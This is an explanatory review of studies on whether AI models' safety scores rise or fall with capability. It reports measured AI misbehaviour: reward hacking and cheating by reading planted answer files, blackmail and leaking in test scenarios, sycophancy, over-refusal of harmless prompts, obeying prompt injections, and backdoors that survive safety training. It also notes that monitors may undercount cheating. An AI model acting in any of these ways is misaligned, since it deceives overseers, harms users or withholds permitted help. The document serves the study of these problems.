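They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, two mathematics tests and several tests of common sense. Let $B_{ij}$ be the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$. They first put every benchmark on the same scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation:

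$$z_{ij} = \frac{B_{ij} - \bar B_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Each model is now a point in a space with twelve dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which those points are most spread out. A direction here is a list of twelve weights $w_j$ whose squares add up to 1, and the capability score is the weighted sum

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

If all twelve benchmarks gave consistent results across the models, every weight would be about 0.29 and the score would amount to an ordinary average. A benchmark whose results match the others poorly gets a smaller weight.

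The method finds a "main direction" in any table of numbers, even a meaningless one, so it matters how much of the variation that direction explains. It explained 70.8% for the chat models and 78.3% for a separate set of 27 base models, which had only been pretrained. With this few models, twelve unrelated benchmarks would give roughly 20%. A single number is therefore a fair summary of capability, but not of agentic skill, which none of the twelve benchmarks measured.

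For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues reversed the scores where necessary so that higher meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation with the capability score. As a yardstick, they noted that two of their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other, and they treated anything below 0.40 as low. Some of their results for chat models:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
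|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | +0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answers correctly when the text settles the question | +0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoids stereotypes when the text settles nothing | −0.37 |
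| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

These numbers come from an older panel that included Llama-2 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, so nobody should expect the same values from the models of 2026. The spread is still instructive, because a writer could have cited sycophancy as evidence of a trade-off or ETHICS as evidence that capability and safety rise together.

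The strongest negative correlation, for WMDP, is the least interesting, because WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and reverses the scale, so models with more of that knowledge score lower. ETHICS and TruthfulQA, at the other end of the table, reward knowledge, and more capable models have more of it. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while tests of behavioural tendencies don't, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

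Sycophancy looks more like a trade-off, since more capable models flattered more, but an alignment tax can't explain the pattern. The correlation was −0.66 among base models, which have had no safety training, and almost the same among chat models.

### A metric that works within a model and misleads across models

Sometimes a correlation with capability comes from the arithmetic of the metric. Ren and colleagues give a neat example with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the model's confidence in its answer, and $a(c)$ is the share of answers given with that confidence that turn out right, then

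$$E\big[(c-y)^2\big] = E\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big] + E\big[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\big]$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as a model's accuracy approaches 100% and doesn't measure honesty about confidence.

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. If a developer fixes the overconfidence so that the model states 60%, the score falls to 0.24, entirely because of better calibration. A second model that is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. This second model is overconfident, but its Brier score is still much better than that of the first model after perfect calibration.

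The Brier score is therefore useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, where refinement barely changes, but misleading for comparing different models. Across chat models, Brier scores (reversed so that higher is better) had a correlation of 0.96 with MMLU accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for root mean square calibration error, which is the square root of the calibration term alone. A chart of Brier scores over successive releases would show a steady improvement in "safety" that came almost entirely from higher accuracy.

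The same effect can work in the opposite direction and make weak models look safe, as it does in one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited.

### Four agent-safety tests and 22 models

The question behind that audit was a practical one. A company choosing a model to run as an agent may look at a single safety benchmark, and Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether it matters which one. They ran the official code of four benchmarks on up to 22 models that nine developers had released in 2024 and 2025:

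- R-Judge gives the model 571 records of agents at work and asks whether each one is unsafe.
- InjecAgent places hostile instructions in the material that an agent reads through its tools (an attack called prompt injection) and records whether the agent obeys them.
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out 44 harmful tasks with several steps each. The safety score is 1 minus the average share of the grading criteria that the agent satisfied.
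- AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, but only five models completed it, too few to use.

The capability score was the MMLU and GPQA composite described earlier. The three outside measures were success at 40 simulated retail tasks, misalignment safety (behavior in the blackmail and leaking scenarios), and jailbreak safety (resistance to 50 forbidden requests under three jailbreak templates).

R-Judge can look like mostly a test of capability or hardly related to it, depending on the metric. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. Always answering "unsafe" earns an F1 of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, had a correlation of +0.16 with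 MMLU on the same answers.

AgentHarm has a different weakness: it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models with scores on all three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest, at 0.89. This small model produced valid output on only 116 of InjecAgent's 300 items, so failed attempts probably account for some of its safety score. Claude-3-Haiku, an older model that refused 60% of the harmless prompts in a separate test, came second. The rank correlation between the 18 models' AgentHarm safety and their developer-reported GPQA scores is about +0.11. Without those two models, it is about +0.46. The argument for excluding Llama-3.1-8B is decent, but the argument for excluding Claude-3-Haiku is much weaker. A reader who sees only the final correlation can't tell which models the analyst excluded.

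In July 2026, Wang and colleagues extended the panel for two of the three outside measures tested for correlation with capability.

| Outcome | Original panel | Expanded panel | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated | none |
| Misalignment safety | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.25 to +0.78 |
| Jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) | −0.14 to +0.69 |

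(The −0.45 quoted earlier for the original panel is the same result with capability rescaled over the larger set of models.)

Both intervals for the change include zero, so it's unclear whether either correlation changed. The −0.44 correlation itself had a wide interval, from −0.85 to +0.09. The mix of developers doesn't explain the difference between the panels, because the median correlation was −0.17 when Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the expanded panel with the same number of models per developer as the original.

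The original panel gives much firmer evidence that capability relates differently to task success and to safety. Across the 20 models with both measurements, the MMLU and GPQA capability composite had a correlation of +0.60 with success on retail tasks and −0.41 with misalignment safety, measured as refraining from blackmail. The difference of about 1.0 (interval 0.49 to 1.48) remained after removing any single model or developer. This doesn't establish a trade-off, because the correlation with safety could still be zero, but it counts against the idea that safety simply comes with competence.

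In Wang and colleagues' data, safety tests predicted one another mainly when they measured nearly the same thing, so there was no general safety ranking for capability to trade off against. They removed the part of each test's ranking that capability could predict and compared what was left. The correlation was then +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, which both measure compliance with harmful requests, but only +0.13 between AgentHarm and misalignment safety.

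### What seven or eighteen models can show

The two safety tests whose correlation went from −0.64 over seven models to +0.02 over eighteen were R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, shows how little either number establishes. It transforms the correlation $r$ so that its sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of models $n$, adds and subtracts the margin, and transforms back:

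$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For the seven models ($r = -0.64$), the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.94 to +0.22, which is compatible with anything from a nearly perfect trade-off to a mild positive relation. For the eighteen models ($r = +0.02$), it runs from −0.45 to +0.48, which rules out a very strong relation of either sign but not a moderate one.

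If a panel shows a correlation of exactly zero, the interval around it is:

| Number of models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 to +0.88 |
| 7 | −0.75 to +0.75 |
| 18 | −0.47 to +0.47 |
| 26 | −0.39 to +0.39 |
| 40 | −0.31 to +0.31 |
| 97 | −0.20 to +0.20 |

For the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, the formula gives an interval of +0.64 to +0.92 for ETHICS and −0.84 to −0.38 for sycophancy, so these two correlations did have opposite signs among those models. The interval for ambiguous BBQ, −0.66 to +0.02, barely includes zero.

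Wang and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute size in a quarter of random seven-model draws, which is about what chance alone produces. If there is no true relation, the formula puts the probability at 27%. A team that checks four pairs of benchmarks on seven models should therefore expect to find roughly one "strong" relation even if none exists, and it will naturally want to write about that one.

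The formula also understates the uncertainty here. Its intervals are slightly too narrow for rank correlations, and it assumes the models are independent random draws, which they aren't, since six of the 22 come from OpenAI. The eighteen-model correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when developers were removed one at a time.

Another result from the audit shows more clearly the problem with assuming that the models are a random sample. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity was 0.85 over the first nine models but 0.16 over twenty, far below the first figure's interval of 0.43 to 0.97. The most likely explanation is that the first nine models differed systematically from the later ones. Researchers tend to start with models that are famous or easy to run, and no formula based on sample size corrects for that.

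Small panels are just as poor at showing that a relation is absent. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presents each medical scenario in two versions, one worded as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's consultation, and measures how much more useful information models leave out for the patient. Before testing, Gringras ranked the models by how much safety training they seemed to have had, and predicted that more safety training would go with a bigger gap. This gap resembles an alignment tax because it concerns help that a model could give but withholds.

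Across the five models that qualified for the test, the correlation was +0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.79 to +0.85. With so few models, only a correlation above 0.90 would have counted as significant, so the result isn't good evidence that safety training makes no difference to withholding. Gringras also tested whether the correlation was demonstrably within 0.30 of zero, and it wasn't. By Fisher's formula, passing that test would take about 32 models even if the observed correlation were exactly zero.

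The correlation across the five points also depends heavily on one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first for safety training and had the largest gap, +0.65. Leaving it out changes the correlation from +0.10 to −0.80. Claude Opus was grading its own answers when it got the +0.65, and the gap was only +0.06 when a different model graded them.

### Developers with similar capability and different safety

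Capability explains little of the variation in safety, and in the audit by Wang and colleagues, a model's developer explained more. They first removed the part of the safety ranking that capability predicts, then measured how much of the remaining spread lay between developers, on a scale from 0 (developers don't differ) to 1 (all of the spread is between them). Over 33 models from seven developers, the effect size was 0.34 for misalignment safety and 0.57 for jailbreak safety. Dropping one developer at a time gave ranges of 0.27 to 0.39 and 0.41 to 0.69, so no single developer accounted for the result.

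OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had nearly the same capability score, but their misalignment safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Among the more capable models in the panel, misalignment safety ranged from 0.01 to 1.00.

The correlation between capability and safety also differed from one developer's models to the next:

| Developer | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety | Models |
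|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Weighted average | −0.14 | +0.26 | 30 |

This table has too few models per developer to show that Anthropic and OpenAI have learned to make models safer as they get more capable, or that Mistral's models become less safe with every gain in capability. Four models can be in only 24 possible orders. If the order is random, the correlation is 0.4 or more in absolute size three times out of four, and a perfect −1.00 or +1.00 one time in twelve. The table has six correlations based on four models, so one perfect score among them is no great surprise. Qwen's correlations of −0.90 and +0.80 are more informative because they concern the same five models. They have opposite signs, so for that developer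 at least, a single answer about "capability and safety" would be meaningless.

A company's models also differ in age, purpose and training recipe, so these figures aren't the same thing as correlation within a model family.

The effect sizes are better supported than the individual correlations, but they don't identify a cause. "Developer" stands for everything that differs between companies, including training data, the amount of safety work, taste, and the choice of which models to release. MMLU and GPQA may also miss agentic skills in which the companies' models differ. Still, the result fits badly with the idea that every developer faces the same fixed trade-off between capability and safety. If o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 can have the same capability but such different safety scores, then at least one of them was far from the limit of how safe a model can be at that capability.

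An attack competition in spring 2025 produced a similar result with different methods. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 models. A model's size and raw capability had little connection with how well it resisted the attacks. Anthropic's models resisted them best, including the small and already dated Claude 3.5 Haiku.

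### Cheating among the models of late 2026

Newer comparisons mostly test what a model does as an agent rather than what it will say. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan opened its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 safety benchmarks that it runs on current models. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Three more OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each. At the other end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

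GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are also among the most capable models on general release, while Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models. The cheating rates therefore suggest that more capable models cheat less. But OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top seven places, and the same pattern would be just as likely if they had worked harder to prevent cheating and also happened to make strong models. Because the seven models come from only two developers, they are closer to two independent observations than to seven.

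Another benchmark in the same tracker ranks the models differently. On prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A different Google model was the worst of those named on the other benchmark.

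The dashboard described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* has separate leaderboards for capability and risk. The risk leaderboard averages six tests into an index from 0 to 100. A correlation between the two leaderboards would be easy to compute, but even with this averaging, its sign could depend on which six tests the organisation picked.

A second test of cheating, from autumn 2026, shows why the direction is hard to determine even for one kind of behaviour. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult assignments in ten categories, and most assignments included an opportunity to cheat. For example, an agent asked to work out from the scenery where a photograph was taken might come across a file containing the coordinates. This counted as cheating only if the agent tried to read or use the file.

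Overall cheating rates for nine current agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Rates often differed widely between models from the same developer. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 47% and GPT-6 Sol's was 72%, while Claude Fable 5.1's was 46%, far above that of Opus 5.5. Three of the nine agents also have published Gray Swan results. Opus 5.5 does far better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both tests, but those two rank in the opposite order on each. Rates also varied by task category, with GPT-6 Sol cheating on every knowledge-work assignment but on no software-engineering task.

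Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than their successors on four matched tasks. Here greater capability goes with worse behaviour, the reverse of what the Gray Swan ranking suggests. Part of the reason is that the older models found fewer of the planted clues. The rate of cheating through a clue is a product:

$$P(\text{cheats}) = P(\text{finds the clue}) \times P(\text{cheats, given that it found the clue})$$

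Suppose a weak agent finds the clue 20% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and each uses the clue half the time after finding it. Their cheating rates are 10% and 45%, even though they are equally willing to cheat. AgentHarm has a similar problem, where inability is mistaken for safety. In CheatBench, this explains only part of the difference between models, because Phan and colleagues found that the older models also cheated less often after finding a clue. Cheating also varied by task. On all the examples tested, GPT-5 cheated on 95% of the photograph tasks and 5% of the protein-design tasks.

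Imperfect detection could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measured cheating with an automated monitor that read each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If more capable agents are better at cheating in ways that a monitor overlooks, their cheating will be undercounted more, and a correlation across models will make capability look safer than it is.

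## How the relation changes with model size

Comparing small and large models from the same family removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons across companies. Size also matters for extrapolation, because if safety falls with capability among small models but rises with it among large ones, inexpensive experiments on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

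Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, reports exactly this kind of reversal. Amin collected scores for 63 base models in 16 families on two main tests. In HellaSwag, which Amin treats as a test of reasoning, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The other test was TruthfulQA, whose scores rose with capability among the chat models in *Safetywashing*. For each pair of neighbouring sizes in a family, Amin computed a "local coupling":

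$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta\,\text{TruthfulQA}}{\Delta\,\text{HellaSwag}}$$

If HellaSwag scores rise by 10 points from one model size to the next and TruthfulQA scores fall by 2, the local coupling is −0.2. Amin calls a negative value an alignment tax and a positive value an alignment bonus.

The most striking result comes from Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that all learned from the same text in the same order. Across those eight models the two scores had a Pearson correlation of −0.989. Among models above 7 billion parameters in the Llama, Falcon and OPT families, the correlation was above +0.78. The size at which the local coupling changed sign varied widely:

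| Family | Number of models | Size at the sign change (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7.0 |
| Phi | 4 | none found |
| Qwen3 | 5 | none found |

The developers of Phi and Qwen3 selected their training text more carefully. In the blog post *The Alignment Tax Is Not a Law of Nature* (2026), Amin infers from this that good data can remove the tax altogether, and concludes that the tax was a temporary phase.

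### Two steady trends

A correlation of −0.989 looks like strong evidence that the two abilities compete. But any two scores that change steadily with size will correlate strongly over eight sizes, whatever links them. Suppose one score rises by 4 points at each step up in size and another falls by 1 point, and each also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of its step. Measured in steps, a steady trend over eight sizes has a variance of 5.25, so the correlation will typically be about

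$$r \approx -\frac{5.25}{5.25 + 0.25^2} \approx -0.99$$

This matches the Pythia result, although nothing in the example makes one score depend on the other.

Amin also ran a permutation test, which shuffles one set of scores many times and counts how often chance produces a correlation at least as strong. The resulting p-value of 0.00004 rules out that the scores are unrelated to each other and to size, but it can't show whether the two abilities compete or their trends share a cause. A better test would check whether TruthfulQA scores fell most at the steps between sizes where HellaSwag scores rose most. However, eight sizes give only seven steps, and by Fisher's approximation a correlation over seven points must be at least about 0.75 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero.

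The −0.989 correlation must include the two largest Pythia models, for which truthfulness had supposedly begun to improve. Only six Pythia models are below the sign change at 3.5 billion parameters, and six scores have only 720 possible orders, so a permutation test on those six could not give a p-value below 0.001. If all eight points lie that close to a falling line, any improvement in the largest models was slight. Amin's 95% interval for the sign change runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends past the largest Pythia model. The Pythia data are therefore much stronger evidence that truthfulness fell than that it later improved.

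Larger Pythia models did worse on TruthfulQA, and size is probably the cause, since the models differ in little else. The decline is not necessarily due to better reasoning. A tiny model may not have learned the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, a somewhat larger one picks them up from the web, and a much larger one may also learn that they are false. That would produce a U-shaped curve even if reasoning and truthfulness did not compete. Amin credits earlier researchers with documenting the U shape.

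Amin reports similar correlations when other tests replace HellaSwag, with −0.941 for common sense and −0.792 for knowledge. All three correlations use the same TruthfulQA scores, so they are not independent confirmations. Scores on the capability tests rise with model size while TruthfulQA scores fall, so any of these tests will correlate negatively with TruthfulQA.

The strength of the correlation also depends on whether model families are pooled. The correlation was about −0.98 within each of the BLOOM, Cerebras and GPT-Neo families, but only −0.43 within OPT. When Amin pooled the models below the sign change, it was −0.53, according to an April 2026 version of *CAPE*, Amin's online dashboard for the project.

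Some of the positive correlations for larger models are inflated by how the models were selected. Amin sorted models into a "tax" group if their local coupling was below −0.1 and a "bonus" group if it was above +0.1, then computed correlations within each group. Selecting models whose capability and safety scores move together locally almost guarantees a positive correlation. The correlation in the bonus group was +0.71, and it rose to +0.82 after Amin subtracted each family's average, which is about what one would expect from the sorting alone. The correlation of more than +0.78 for models over 7 billion parameters is better evidence, because Amin selected those models by size.

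### A ratio with a small denominator

Local coupling is the change in TruthfulQA divided by the change in HellaSwag, so it can become very large or reverse sign when HellaSwag changes little. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two models has one of about 2.3 points if their errors are independent. The standard error of the local coupling is then about 0.16 if HellaSwag rises by 14 points between two sizes, and more than 1 if it rises by only 2. Amin treats values between −0.1 and +0.1 as a transition zone, but the standard error is larger than 0.1 even with the 14-point rise.

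On the dashboard, Amin applies the same ratio to newer models' scores on GPQA and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and some of the results are extreme. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.6, the SWE-bench score rose by 1.2 points and the GPQA score by 17.2, so the local coupling was +14.3. If Opus had scored 1.3 points lower on SWE-bench, a difference of six or seven of the 500 problems, the local coupling would have been −172.

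Another problem with the ratio is that it is positive when both scores fall, so a model that got worse on both would count as being in the bonus phase. Reporting the two differences side by side would avoid both problems, as would fitting a smooth curve to each score.

### Locating the sign change

The sixtyfold range in the model size at which the sign changes, from 0.12 to 7 billion parameters, depends on the least certain entry at each end. OPT's supposed threshold is 0.12 billion, but its smallest model has 0.125 billion parameters, so no OPT model lies below the threshold. OPT's correlation is −0.43, so the two scores cannot both have risen at every step above that size. Falcon, whose threshold is 7 billion, has three models and therefore only two ratios. Without these two families, the range is 1.3 to 3.5 billion.

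Amin presents OLMo, a family from the research institute AI2, as independent confirmation of the transition. From OLMo-1B to OLMo-7B, HellaSwag rose by 13.9 points and TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%, so the local coupling was 0.000. This supposedly placed the 1-billion-parameter model exactly on the predicted boundary between tax and bonus. But Amin had used OLMo to draw that boundary. With both scores written as fractions, it has the form

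$$\text{TruthfulQA}_c = \sqrt{k \cdot \text{HellaSwag}}$$

and Amin chose the constant $k$ to fit OLMo. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on OLMo's training text, gives OLMo-1B a HellaSwag score of 62.5. That makes $k = 0.311^2/0.625 \approx 0.155$, and putting $k$ back into the formula returns 0.311. A model used to calibrate a boundary will always lie on it.

The estimate of zero is also imprecise. Sampling error on TruthfulQA alone gives it a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to +0.3. It averages over the whole range from 1 to 7 billion parameters, so a truthfulness score that fell and then recovered would give the same value as one that never changed. The two models also differed in how much text they were trained on. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced the models, lists 2 trillion tokens for the smaller one and 2.46 trillion for the larger.

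The boundary did better on families that Amin hadn't used to draw it. It correctly predicted the sign of the local coupling for 15 of 18 steps in OPT, BLOOM and Cerebras. Neighbouring steps tend to have the same sign, so these are fewer than 18 independent predictions, but they are still a real test of the boundary, unlike OLMo.

Amin also names results that would count against the theory, including a family of at least five models between 0.1 and 10 billion parameters with no sign change. This commitment is useful but weak in practice. When Phi and Qwen3 showed no sign change, Amin took their thresholds to lie below the smallest model tested, and the same explanation could fit almost any family in which the relation is never negative.

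### Dividing by width

Amin divided every benchmark score by the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token inside its layers), measured relative to the width of the smallest Pythia model. The correlations then became strongly positive, going from −0.989 to +0.963 for Pythia and from −0.428 to +0.926 for OPT. Amin takes this as a sign that the negative relation arises because narrow models have too little room at their output to express both abilities.

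Dividing two quantities by the same growing number tends to make them correlate, as Karl Pearson described in 1897. Suppose that across a model family one score rises from 30 to 60, another falls from 25 to 20, and width grows tenfold. After dividing by relative width, the first score falls from 30 to 6 and the second from 25 to 2. The two are now strongly positively correlated, mostly because of the change in width. Amin concedes that the division can create a spurious correlation and cites a direct measurement inside the models as separate evidence.

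That measurement is the cosine of the angle between the model's internal states on reasoning prompts and its states on truthfulness prompts. Amin also calls this coupling, but it differs from the ratio of benchmark changes. In Pythia-1B, the cosine fell from 0.725 in the hidden layers to 0.639 after the output layer, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. In Pythia-410M, however, the output layer increased it by 0.15. Truthfulness was already falling with size at 410M, so an output bottleneck can't be the general reason for the fall.

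Amin also tried to correct models by adding a "truth direction" to their internal states. This changed the output on 60% of prompts for Pythia-410M, 30% for Pythia-1B and 20% for Pythia-2.8B. Amin counts these changes as corrections, but they didn't necessarily make the answers truer. For example, when given an incomplete logic puzzle about whether penguins can fly, the altered 410M model output that the Antarctic is a paradise for penguins.

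### No safety training, and later no safety score

Even if all these objections failed, Amin's result wouldn't measure an alignment tax, because base models have had no safety training that could lower their scores. Amin measured a correlation across models within one family at a time. Bai and colleagues trained models of several sizes on human preferences and found a similar pattern, with losses in small models and gains in large ones. But those were effects of training, and the similarity doesn't show that the two patterns have the same cause.

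*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) extends the claim to current systems, with a correlation of +0.72 across 34 models from ten developers. The correlation is between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning. Neither test measures safety or truthfulness. The result agrees with other evidence for a general capability factor, but it can't show that capability and safety rise together at the frontier.

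The value has changed with the set of models. It was +0.85 over 20 models in the dashboard and +0.65 over a core set of 23 in the paper. Model developers reported most of the scores. It seems safe to conclude that the value is positive for this pair of capability tests.

### Different risks, different trends

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, collected earlier findings on how safety problems change with size and sorted them by the kind of risk. A selection:

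| Risk | Worse in larger models | Better in larger models | Flat or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Attacks that fill the prompt with examples need fewer of them | Models trained with RLHF are harder to break, 2.7 to 52 billion parameters | No correlation with size within families, 7 to 70 billion |
| Poisoned training data | More susceptible, 1.5 to 72 billion | none listed | No reported size trend for harmful fine-tuning |
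| Sycophancy | More agreement with the user's stated view | Fewer shortcuts based on language alone, in image models | Common across assistants |
| Truthfulness | The largest pretrained models are the least truthful | More accurate on TruthfulQA with a prompt for a helpful, honest assistant | Accuracy rises but honesty doesn't |
| Deception and backdoors | Backdoors survive safety training best in the largest models | Less undetected deception under a good lie detector, 1 to 405 billion | none listed |
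| Reward hacking | More capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards | A 6.9-billion model over-optimizes less than a 1-billion one | Weak dependence on size |
| Alignment tax | none listed | A tax below about 10 billion, a bonus at 13 and 52 billion | A tax on one language test with no size trend |

Most of these comparisons involve only two to five sizes, so few would rate above the lowest grade of stability. They still cast doubt on any single claim about how safety changes with scale. Even within the Qwen2.5-VL family of image models, visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% to 95.3% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%.

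The truthfulness row shows that larger models can be less truthful without a prompt and more truthful with one, on the same benchmark. The model sizes at which Amin finds a sign change therefore apply to one way of asking the questions, and a different prompt could change those sizes or remove the sign change.

### The effort needed to correct a model

Canale then asked how much work it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same level of safety. For a given risk $r$, Canale models this alignment burden as a power of model size $N$:

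$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

Doubling a model's size multiplies the burden by $2^{\alpha_r}$. If the exponent $\alpha_r$ is 1, the burden also doubles, so it stays a constant share of any budget that grows in proportion to size. That share falls as models grow if the exponent is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a model 100 times larger has 10 times the burden, which is a tenth of the original share.

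The threshold depends on which budget is used. If a developer increases the amount of training text in proportion to model size $N$, training compute grows as $N^2$, and the threshold measured against compute would be 2 instead of 1.

To estimate the exponents, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters using LoRA, with the same recipe at every size. Canale had preregistered the study, meaning that the targets, the analysis and the rules for a verdict were public before any results were. There were three main risks, all tested with two-choice questions:

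- For truthfulness, the model had to choose the false answer on at most 10% of TruthfulQA items.
- For stated dispositions, it had to choose the risky answer on at most 5% of questions about matters such as seeking power or accepting correction.
- For sycophancy, it had to match the opinion of a user described in the prompt at most 55% of the time.

Canale counted the training examples each model needed to reach its target and stay there at the next checkpoint, then converted that number into compute. Canale excluded any checkpoint at which the model's MMLU score had fallen by more than 2 points.

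| Risk | Exponent | Interval used for the verdict | Burden when size doubles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | × 0.97 | Grows more slowly than size |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | × 1.39 | Grows more slowly than size |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | × 1.85 | Undetermined |

(The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals to allow for testing several risks at once. A risk got a verdict of slower growth only if its whole interval lay below 0.9.)

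Larger models can take more computing power to correct even when the exponent is below 1. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, and on the fitted curve, correcting its dispositions takes about 11 times as much computing power. It needs far fewer examples, but each one takes more computing power to process.

How common a problem was before correction was a poor predictor of how many examples were needed to fix it. Agreement with the user's stated view initially rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, yet 128 to 256 examples were enough to reach the sycophancy target at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate of risky dispositions stayed between 37% and 48% at every size, but the number of examples needed to correct them fell as model size increased.

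The truthfulness exponent is less certain than its interval suggests. The target was 10% false answers. The smallest model started at 53% and the largest at 12%, so the largest had to improve by only 2 percentage points. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, with an interval that reached 1.00, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way. Much of the apparent advantage of large models came from starting closer to the target. The same kind of check barely changed the exponent for dispositions.

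Neither exponent was constant across the range. Fitting only models with at least 3 billion parameters raised the estimate for dispositions from 0.48 to 0.71. At 72 billion, curved fits put the local exponents at 0.99 for dispositions and 1.15 for truthfulness, with wide intervals. Canale shows why the exponent should rise in this way if the burden is a sum of several power laws. Suppose one part of the burden is $100\,N^{0.5}$ and another is $N^{1.2}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters. The combined exponent is 0.51 at 1 billion parameters, 0.64 at 100 billion and 0.89 at 1,000 billion, because the faster-growing part makes up a growing share of the total. A fit to small models would miss most of that increase.

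Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition studies on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for disposition, and both verdicts held under the rule chosen in advance. However, the disposition verdict depended on the smallest model. Without it, the exponent was 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20). The advantage had the same sign in this second model family, but its size was much less certain.

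For sycophancy, the result at the largest model size depended heavily on a single training run. The only preregistered run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, which suggested that correction gets much harder at the top of the size range. After seeing this, Canale added two more runs at that size, and both needed only 128 to 256 examples. Including all three runs lowered the exponent from 0.89 to 0.83 and removed the apparent jump.

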